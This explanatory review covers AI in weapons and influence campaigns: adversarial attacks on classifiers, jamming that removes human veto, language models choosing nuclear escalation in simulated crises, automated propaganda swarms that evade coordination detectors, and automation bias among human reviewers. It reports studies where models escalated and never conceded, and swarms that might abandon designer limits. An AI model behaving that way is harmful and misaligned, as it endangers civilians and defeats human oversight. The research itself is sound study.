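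Small changes designed to fool a classifier can also make it misread an object. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the classifier misread the sign in every laboratory photograph and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifier. An enemy usually wouldn't, but might capture a munition and study it.

A classifier can misidentify unfamiliar objects even when nobody is trying to deceive it. If it was trained to recognise only tanks, missile launchers, trucks and buses, it may label a mobile crane a missile launcher because that is the closest match. Engineers can add a category for unknown objects, but the software then has to detect that the crane fits none of the other categories, which is hard when it resembles one of them.

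None of these tests involved an autonomous weapon in service, and newer classifiers probably do better. They may do much better in snow once engineers have trained them on enough pictures of it. But an enemy has good reason to look for conditions the engineers missed, and the officer may not learn about those conditions until after the strike.

### Jamming and the lost veto

The obvious safeguard against such classifier mistakes is to have a person look at the target before the strike. To do this remotely, an operator needs a radio link that carries video from the drone and commands to it.

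Jamming drowns out these signals with stronger ones. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, which favours a jammer near the target. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal arrives 400 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help, but the operator's disadvantage grows as the drone approaches the target, which is when a last look would be most useful.

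Designers have to choose what the drone does once it loses contact. It can return or crash somewhere harmless. It can continue towards a target the operator has already marked, which requires terminal guidance. Or it can look for a new target, which makes it an autonomous weapon. A drone that always turns back is safest for civilians, but the enemy can then protect a whole position with one jammer.

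When the link is lost, the operator can also no longer veto an attack, so a weapon that had a human on the loop now has a human out of the loop, even though nobody has changed its settings. The 2012 US directive addressed part of this problem by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when communications fail.

A wargame experiment at RAND, an American research organisation, gives some support to the military case for autonomy. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones in company-level battles. The remotely operated vehicles had disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. But the result depends on assumptions about how well the vehicles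 fight, because the researchers also adapted the game's combat statistics.

Designers can deal with jamming without letting a drone choose its own targets. If terminal guidance works, a person can pick the target from outside the jammer's range and the drone can steer itself the rest of the way. Drones can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Forces in Ukraine use both methods. Autonomy is most attractive when the target moves or is hidden at launch, which is also when the officer knows least about what the munition will find.

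### The same error many times over

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre defined an autonomous weapon's damage potential as the amount of damage it could do before a person was able to correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long a failure lasts.

A person can halt a semi-autonomous weapon after its first mistake, but a supervised weapon keeps firing until someone understands what is wrong and intervenes. If a gun fires every two seconds and its crew needs 20 seconds to react, it fires about ten shots before the crew stops it. A weapon that nobody can reach may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition.

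Scharre was especially worried that many weapons of the same type would fail at once. A hundred munitions with identical software might well misread a scene in the same way at the same moment, which a hundred soldiers are unlikely to do.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether weapons are likely to fail separately or all at once. Suppose each of 100 munitions has a 2% chance of attacking its own side. If the failures are independent, we should expect about two, and the chance of ten or more is below 1 in 10,000. Now suppose all 100 share a flaw that makes them attack their own side when they receive a certain radio signal, and the chance of receiving it is 2%. The expected number of failures is still two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 fail together.

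Scharre listed hacking, deliberate manipulation by the enemy, software errors and unexpected interactions with the environment as possible causes of failure. Testing makes such failures rarer, but a complex system can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can test. He assumed that autonomous weapons would normally work and obey the law, so his argument doesn't depend on their being inaccurate. He thought the risks of very simple ones might be manageable in limited, controlled settings.

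One advantage of identical software is that once engineers find a flaw, they can fix it in every copy. Armies can also reduce the danger by mixing software versions or by launching a few munitions first. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out that armies have an incentive to keep people in the chain of decisions, because they risk killing their own troops faster than anyone can intervene.

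### When both sides automate

Fast errors become more dangerous if the other side's machines respond to them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes, partly because of automated trading. No authority can halt a battle between two armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Players gave their systems more or less autonomy to signal their resolve, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

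The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody much cared. Instead, people died in the game, and Wong recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that "it was a different game after that". The report concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

The game gives a concrete example of a plausible mechanism, but it can't show how likely that mechanism is, because the rules and the players determined how fast and how rashly the machines acted. RAND called the study exploratory.

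*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, used a more controlled design and reached a more reassuring result. In 2023 it brought together 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience for a fictional crisis between two nuclear powers. It randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had integrated AI. Each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The players did not know that the rival's moves followed a script that became steadily more aggressive.

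The groups' first-round choices did not differ significantly, and over 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. That conclusion seems too strong, because an experiment with 29 players could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, whereas RAND was concerned about weapons that act before people can respond.

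Even so, armies may not need to settle this question before taking precautions. According to Breaking Defense, experts in another tabletop game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refuses or cheats.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models make the decisions in simulated crises. The concern is that these models, though unlike the classifier in a munition, could advise the people who decide whether to launch a munition, or write the options those people choose from.

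In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models govern fictional countries. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and arms races occasionally ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

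*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. The study is valuable because the later nuclear studies include no comparison with people.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides acted simultaneously, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

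At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only once deliberately, when Gemini chose it. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. The opponent could see the result but not that it was an accident.

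GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A test without a deadline would have made it look much safer. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so, as Payne acknowledges, the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

The scoring probably explains part of the escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that showed restraint against an aggressive opponent was therefore likely to lose. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in its games without a deadline against other models, and it lost all of them. Real leaders can also lose by being too restrained, but unlike a model in a game, they and their citizens would suffer the consequences of a nuclear war.

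In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, tested whether the structure of the game affects escalation. They let AI players write their own moves in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. With no assigned goals, the players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only after that side was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms.

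This suggests that the goals people give a model may matter more than its own tendencies. But each version was run only a few times, and the game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players wrote free-form moves and mostly had no assigned goals. Other analysts blame training texts that are full of Cold War strategy. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying the goals and the format of the moves. This would help separate the explanations, though nobody has data from a war between nuclear powers to check the results against.

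They also warn that models may repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else was happening in the game. Running such a game a thousand times would measure this tendency very precisely, but would give little evidence of what a sensible French government should do.

The study by Jensen and colleagues is much larger. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, but nuclear use alone stayed below 2% for every model.

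This figure is lower than Payne's 95% partly because Payne counted games rather than individual choices. An average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, an opponent who escalates, or the choice of models.

A fixed list of answers may also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added, models picked it in 19% of their answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives the models gave resembled an option on the original list with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

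The rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This gap could reflect bias or real differences in how these countries plan to use nuclear weapons. The benchmark has no correct answers or human responses that would help distinguish between these explanations.

The most useful finding for anyone who might rely on such advice is that the models often changed their answers between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked only once could have received either.

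## Technical demonstrations and simulations: how automated influence systems work

An influence campaign involves much the same work whether people or software run it: choosing an audience, maintaining fake accounts, writing and posting messages, reading reactions and adjusting. Language models can now do all of this in simulations, but how well they would do it among real people is much less certain.

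### What the software takes over

Suppose a consultancy wants to lower trust in a country's election commission. A decade ago, its analysts would have read polls and local forums to find groups that already distrusted officials. Now they can use a language model to sort thousands of posts by topic and grievance, though someone still has to choose the country and the aim.

Staff also used to invent a biography for each fake account and keep track of what they had posted from it. Software can store the biography and earlier posts and give them to the model each time it writes a new post, so that an account presented as a retired teacher's in March doesn't mention her first job interview in June.

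Influence campaigns often had many accounts copy the same text because writing was expensive. A model can write a new message for each account, in several languages, and use common propaganda techniques. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) gave models propaganda objectives and checked their output with software that detects techniques such as loaded language, appeals to fear and name-calling. The models produced propaganda when prompted to.

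Simple bots could already post on a schedule without a language model, but a model can also choose whether to post something new, reply to someone or share another account's message.

Software has long been able to count likes, but people had to read the responses to work out why users objected, then meet to change the plan. A model can summarise the objections and write new instructions for the campaign's accounts. If those instructions take effect without anyone's approval, the campaign runs as a loop and needs people only to start and stop it.

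Most campaigns probably won't be fully autonomous at first. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) expect earlier operations to be mixed, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and strategic judgement, and software supplying volume, translation and variation.

### Keeping a persona

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik (2025) tested whether language models can stay in character. He used four models small enough to run on good consumer hardware, including one built into the Chrome browser. A campaign that runs a model on its own machines doesn't depend on an AI company that might notice and block it.

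Olejnik wrote eight personas, each with an ideology, a style, a tone and an attitude to the discussion. One was far-right, aggressive and sarcastic. The models replied as these personas to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They replied once to the opening post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind, which produced 11,520 replies.

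Another language model then scored how well each reply fitted its persona. It typically gave scores just above 4 out of 5 and found no refusals. The results depended much more on the choice of persona than on the choice of model, so restricting one model would probably achieve little.

The far-left and far-right personas became more extreme when they replied to counter-arguments. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of their replies to opening posts combined strong rhetoric with recognisably partisan content, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to counter-arguments. The effect depended on the persona, and a far-right persona with an empathetic, analytical style stayed well below the aggressive one.

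No person rated the replies, and the judge was a version of one of the four models tested. Each reply was also a separate exercise, so the experiment shows that a model can take up a role 180 times, which is easier than staying believable over months of conversation with the same people.

Olejnik suggests that defenders could look for accounts that are too consistent. This is plausible, but he didn't measure how consistent real people are, so the method might also flag someone who has held the same angry opinion about immigration for 20 years.

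### Five features that make a swarm hard to detect

Platforms usually find coordinated accounts by looking for similarities that would be unlikely among independent accounts, such as identical text or posts within the same few seconds. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines an AI swarm by five features, each of which makes this kind of detection harder.

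1. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories. An account that has discussed football for a year and then complains about the election commission doesn't look like a new bot repeating a slogan. Its complaint can also draw on its own history, so there is no shared text to match.
2. They coordinate towards a shared goal but vary their tone and content. "The commission lost our ballots" and "My aunt's vote never got counted" support the same story but have almost no words in common.
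3. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and human responses. Accounts that answer different conversations post at different times, and if a platform starts removing posts with a certain pattern, the software can abandon the pattern.
4. They need little human oversight. Bursts of simultaneous posts often come from one person sending the same order to many accounts. Agents that decide for themselves when to post don't have to wait for that order.
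5. They can operate across platforms. If a campaign has one account on each of ten services, no single service has a second account to compare it with.

The later paper on Africa defines a swarm more strictly, as multiple agents that have persistent roles or identities, coordinate, adapt and divide tasks among themselves. It treats a swarm that revises its own goals as speculative.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues did not test their claims about detection, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) later tested some of them in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels during the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then inserted campaigns written by a language model, so they knew which messages a detector should find. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign reworded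 its messages, staggered them or dropped the links.

A detector that compared the meaning of messages across languages found loud campaigns but missed quiet ones. It also wrongly flagged genuine messages from some political perspectives more often than from others.

Genuine users can also look coordinated. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, these channels posted 10,201 messages about the conflict, about ten times as many as on a typical day that summer. About one in ten forwarded messages was passed on within two minutes. A timing detector sensitive enough to detect a careful campaign might therefore also flag many people reacting to the news.

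These results support the claims about varied wording and timing. The claimed advantages of long memory and of operating on several platforms are still supported mostly by argument.

### Coordination from a shared goal

In a human-run campaign, someone has to tell the accounts whom to support. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025; Web Conference 2026) tested whether language-model agents could work this out themselves. The researchers put 50 agents on a simulated platform modelled on X. Ten promoted a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom were sympathetic to the campaign.

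In one condition, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which another agent combined into a ranked plan. The researchers ran each condition three times for 50 rounds.

| | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that boosted teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
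| Similarity in meaning of campaign posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

On some of these measures, knowing who was on the team worked nearly as well as planning together. If this holds outside the simulation, there may be no command channel for investigators to find.

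The coordination was less spontaneous than the paper's title suggests. Its main text says the agents received no explicit coordination guidelines, but its appendix says the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents chose their own tactics, but they may not have come up with the idea of cooperating themselves.

The campaign's agents also weren't very stealthy. Ordinary agents' posts had a similarity score of only about 0.62, so a detector that compared meanings might well have flagged the campaign. Coordination increased re-shares but barely changed the number of comments or the diversity of the audience. All 50 agents ran on the same language model, so results might differ with another model.

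### A whole campaign in simulation

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a complete campaign. Language models controlled simulated civilians, campaign accounts called operators, and a manager that sent the operators private guidance. The campaign went through ten phases:

- reconnaissance, when the software studied the population
- narrative design
- infrastructure, when operators established their accounts
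- content production
- laundering, when they passed material through other sources
- integration into wider conversations
- amplification
- absorption, when civilians could keep encountering the material while operators no longer drove the campaign
- adaptation
- evaluation

The main experiments used 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. Each run had a baseline with the same civilians but no campaign, and the researchers repeated each pair 13 times. They measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 10 and subtracted any change that also happened in the baseline.

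One campaign tried to increase support for eating insects and trust in Russia at the same time. Support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. Another campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. The researchers also ran the system with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators to show that it could work at that size.

To interpret these numbers, one has to know how a simulated civilian changes their mind. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model rates its relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and how confident it is in this reading. A fixed rule then calculates the change in attitude:

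change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

Suppose persuasiveness is 0.5, trust 0.4, the update rate 0.1 and confidence 0.8, and the other factors are 1. The civilian then moves by 0.016 points. If the researchers had set the update rate at 0.2, the civilian would have moved twice as far.

Because the rule changes simulated civilians' attitudes when they see relevant posts, a campaign that shows them enough posts will almost inevitably have some effect. The three statistically significant results show only that the campaign reliably changed those simulated attitudes. Olejnik and colleagues say that they are not estimating real-world persuasion.

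The setting also favoured the campaign, which controlled one in eleven accounts and had summaries of the civilians' attitudes and susceptibility from the reconnaissance phase. A real campaign would have to guess how susceptible people are.

The experiment shows that software can carry out the stages of a campaign in order, reach about half of a simulated population and use its measurements to decide what to do next. This is a fairly impressive result about how a campaign operates.

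We can't learn from a simulated audience how many people would scroll past a message, mention it to a sceptical friend or stay at home on election day. A simulated audience may also differ from real users in simpler ways, such as the content of their messages. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated version of their Telegram channels that followed real daily activity quite well, with a correlation of 0.86, but the simulated messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, and every detector failed in the simulation.

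### Which harms rest on evidence

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say the harms of swarms depend on how platforms, media and governments respond. Their main concern is synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. For example, 30 independent witness reports of chaos at a polling station are strong evidence, but a reader can't distinguish them from reports by 30 accounts that one operator runs, which are hardly any evidence.

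False chatter from a swarm could also make whole groups judge less accurately. Suppose 100 people each estimate something, with a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 1 point. If the same false chatter has influenced them all, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically off by about 4.6 points. The statistics are uncontroversial, but nobody has shown that a swarm can create this much correlation among real voters.

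The table separates the support for several proposed harms from the part that is still projection.

| Proposed harm | Existing support | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic consensus | People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think | Swarms create lasting false majorities |
| Contaminated training data | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites with few human readers | Such material substantially changes what later models tell people |
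| Harassment | Human trolls already harass journalists and politicians | Thousands of adaptive accounts drive critics out of public life |
| Loss of trust | Trust in institutions is declining, and some users are moving to private groups | Swarms make this much worse |
| Damage to elections | Campaigns have already used deepfakes | Coordinated doubt helps a government justify postponing an election or rejecting its result |

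Most of the evidence is about people and older campaigns, not the AI swarms described in the projections. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. This is only partly reassuring. In an article for King's College London, Olejnik argued that we shouldn't expect regular threat reports to capture serious activity easily, since anyone can download a model and run it privately.

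### What the operator still controls

The operator of an automated campaign controls its purpose. In *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik explains that the researchers chose what the campaign should influence, in which direction and within what limits. The software then chose the individual actions, and a controller checked each one against the campaign phase and the account's permissions before it took effect.

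A real operator could add similar checks, but these wouldn't stop the software from inventing a story about election officials burning ballots.

The operator could have every message read before it is posted. If 1,000 accounts each post ten messages a day and a reader spends 15 seconds on each message, the reading takes about 42 hours of work a day, or five to six full-time staff. A government could easily afford that. When nobody reads the messages, the operator may have chosen to save money.

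Having a person read the output also used to have a practical benefit. In a survey experiment with GPT-3, a much older model, *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* reported that propaganda became more persuasive when a person edited the prompt, selected the best outputs, or did both. As models improve, operators may have less reason to keep a person in that role.

After the operator switches off the accounts, other people may keep spreading the story in their own words. By the end of the simulated campaign against public institutions, about 43% of the civilian posts the researchers measured were about the campaign's topic. They didn't measure this share without a campaign, so it's unclear how much of the conversation the campaign caused.

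A story is even harder to withdraw once it has spread beyond the internet. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but journalists and radio hosts may pass on what they read online. A radio listener who hears the story about burned ballots may never see the online correction.

The campaign can also change while it runs. In Olejnik's persona experiment, the instructions stayed the same, but the replies became more extreme when they answered an argument. If extreme replies get more attention and the software rewards attention, the software could favour the accounts that have moved furthest from what the operator wanted, and an operator who looks only at engagement figures would see this as success.

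Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that swarms of agents could also develop shared norms and then abandon the limits their designers set, either spontaneously or because an adversary pushed them. They are extrapolating from experiments in which language-model agents formed conventions among themselves, and no one has documented this happening in a real campaign.

A complete log would help establish who was responsible for changes in attitudes. IO Factory keeps one, so an analyst can trace a change back to particular posts and accounts. A covert operator could also keep a log, but would have an obvious reason to delete it.

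## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Many safeguards for weapons and influence campaigns depend on a person who checks what a machine proposes. For example, an officer approves targets from a list, or an employee reads posts before they go out. These checks protect people only if the reviewer catches the machine's errors, and experiments can measure how often that happens.

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. People can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when they have good reason to follow it.

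### Why checking is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plant operators. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can, often because they consider people unreliable. They leave people to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong, which can be harder than the original job.

Watching an automated system is hard because almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't stay focused on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

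Skills also fade without use. An operator who has only watched for months has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but someone who has to step in suddenly must decide with very little information. Similarly, an officer who used to search drone footage herself might lose her sense of what is normal in a district once software does the searching.

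Checking also takes time that the machine was supposed to save. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Engineers could make the computer work at a pace and by a method that people can follow, but this may lose some of the computer's advantage. In one experiment she cited, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

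Later research broadly supported her. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention, as they probably do in most command posts. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task: identifying an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

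In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI, whether the adviser had finished extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. That figure includes cases where the advice agreed with their first answer, which gave them little reason to switch. Because the advice was random and each question had two possible answers, it agreed about half the time. If almost nobody switched in those cases, participants switched in nearly half of the cases where the advice disagreed with them.

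The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while those who know a lot can tell when to doubt it. The estimate for the group with the most background is less certain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A low rate of switching also isn't always good, because much of the advice was right.

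In the harder rounds, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice. These rounds gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

It's also unclear how much of this switching was a mistake. On average, participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has hardly any evidence to weigh against the advice, so following a well-tested adviser may be sensible rather than a case of automation bias.

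For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When an AI gave wrong advice in these rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians switched about equally often for both.

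The real gap between civilians and cadets may be larger, because wrong advice can't mislead someone whose first answer was already wrong. That was probably the case for more of the civilians, who got 52% of the practice rounds right, while the cadets got 77%.

The reason for the gap is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, but in their analysis neither AI background nor practice accuracy significantly predicted these errors. The cadets may have taken the task more seriously because it resembled their future work. They also did the task three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

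The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The figure almost certainly overstates algorithm aversion, because it appears to include people whose first answer was right and who kept it. Aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from their own combat system.

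### A robot that advises at random

Participants in the aircraft task could check what they saw against a guide. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested people who had to rely on memory alone.

Participants played the operator of an armed drone, after researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked the place as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

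| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, mostly tested in person with a robot or its projection | 423, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Most of the first answers were right, so most of the robot's random objections were wrong, which is why deferring to it reduced accuracy so much. In the other half of the trials, the robot agreed and people almost always kept their answers, so overall accuracy in the first experiment fell less, to roughly 63%.

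The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they still deferred to it, especially when they were unsure. In the first experiment, people who reversed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. People who thought the robot was intelligent were also more likely to defer to it. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a similar pattern in research with real and synthetic faces, where people with a positive view of AI seemed more at risk of being misled.

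The robot's appearance mattered much less. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot objected and 65.1% when a plain machine showed its objection in a text box. So armies probably can't avoid the problem by giving their software a plain interface.

People were less willing to reclassify civilians as enemies than to reclassify enemies as civilians, which suggests that they took the task seriously. But Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of real targeting. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they had no good way to discover that its advice was worthless. The experiments mainly show how much weight people give to an unproven machine's advice when they can't check the facts. An officer who sees a name on a target list but not the evidence behind it is in a similar position.

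### When two are worse than one

Knowing how well a machine would do alone helps in deciding whether a human reviewer is worth having. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

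Combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, with a gain of 0.46, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people, with a loss of 0.54.

In the same research, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with AI advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with AI advice, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

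If this carries over to weapons, a human reviewer helps most with tasks that people do better than the software, which may include recognising that someone is surrendering. But armies often want software for tasks it does better than people, and on those tasks a reviewer may introduce more errors than she removes.

These results don't mean armies should drop the human reviewer. The experiments varied widely, and a missed truck and a bombed hospital may count equally in average accuracy. A reviewer who wrongly rejects many strikes on trucks but prevents one on a hospital could be well worth having.

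### How many errors get through

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 40% of the wrong ones still approves 60. If she also rejects 5% of the 900 correct ones, the army loses 45 valid targets. She approves 915 targets, of which 6.6% are wrong, compared with 10% without review.

She would probably catch more errors with more time. The table uses invented rates for the share of wrong targets she rejects: 15% when she has 20 seconds for each recommendation, 40% with two minutes and 80% with ten minutes. She rejects 5% of correct targets in every case.

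| Time for each recommendation | Total time | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 85 | 9.0% |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 60 | 6.6% |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 20 | 2.3% |

At 20 seconds per recommendation, one person can finish the list in a day, but the review achieves little. If most of the recommendations looked alike, she would reach Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention after 90 of them. At ten minutes each, the list takes about 21 eight-hour shifts. An army could pay for those shifts, but many of the targets might have moved by the time the review was finished.

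The reviewer can also catch more errors by being more suspicious. If she rejects 80% of the wrong targets but also 30% of the correct ones, she approves 20 wrong targets out of 650, or about 3%. She also rejects 270 correct targets. A commander might accept that trade-off in a crowded city, but probably not while under attack.

The overall rejection rate is a poor measure of how well she is doing. With two minutes for each target, she rejects 85 recommendations out of 1,000. Someone who rejected 85 at random would stop only eight or nine wrong ones, and 10% of the approved targets would still be wrong. To tell these two reviewers apart, an inspector would also need to know which recommendations were wrong, either from later investigations or from test cases with known answers.

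### Remedies

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The West Point study is more encouraging about training, though its participants were not randomly assigned to receive it. Warning people that a machine is fallible seems especially ineffective, since Holbrook's robot gave that warning itself.

Bainbridge thought operators would forget classroom theory unless they also practised using it. She recommended using simulators to teach general strategies for unfamiliar faults. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practise on real failures.

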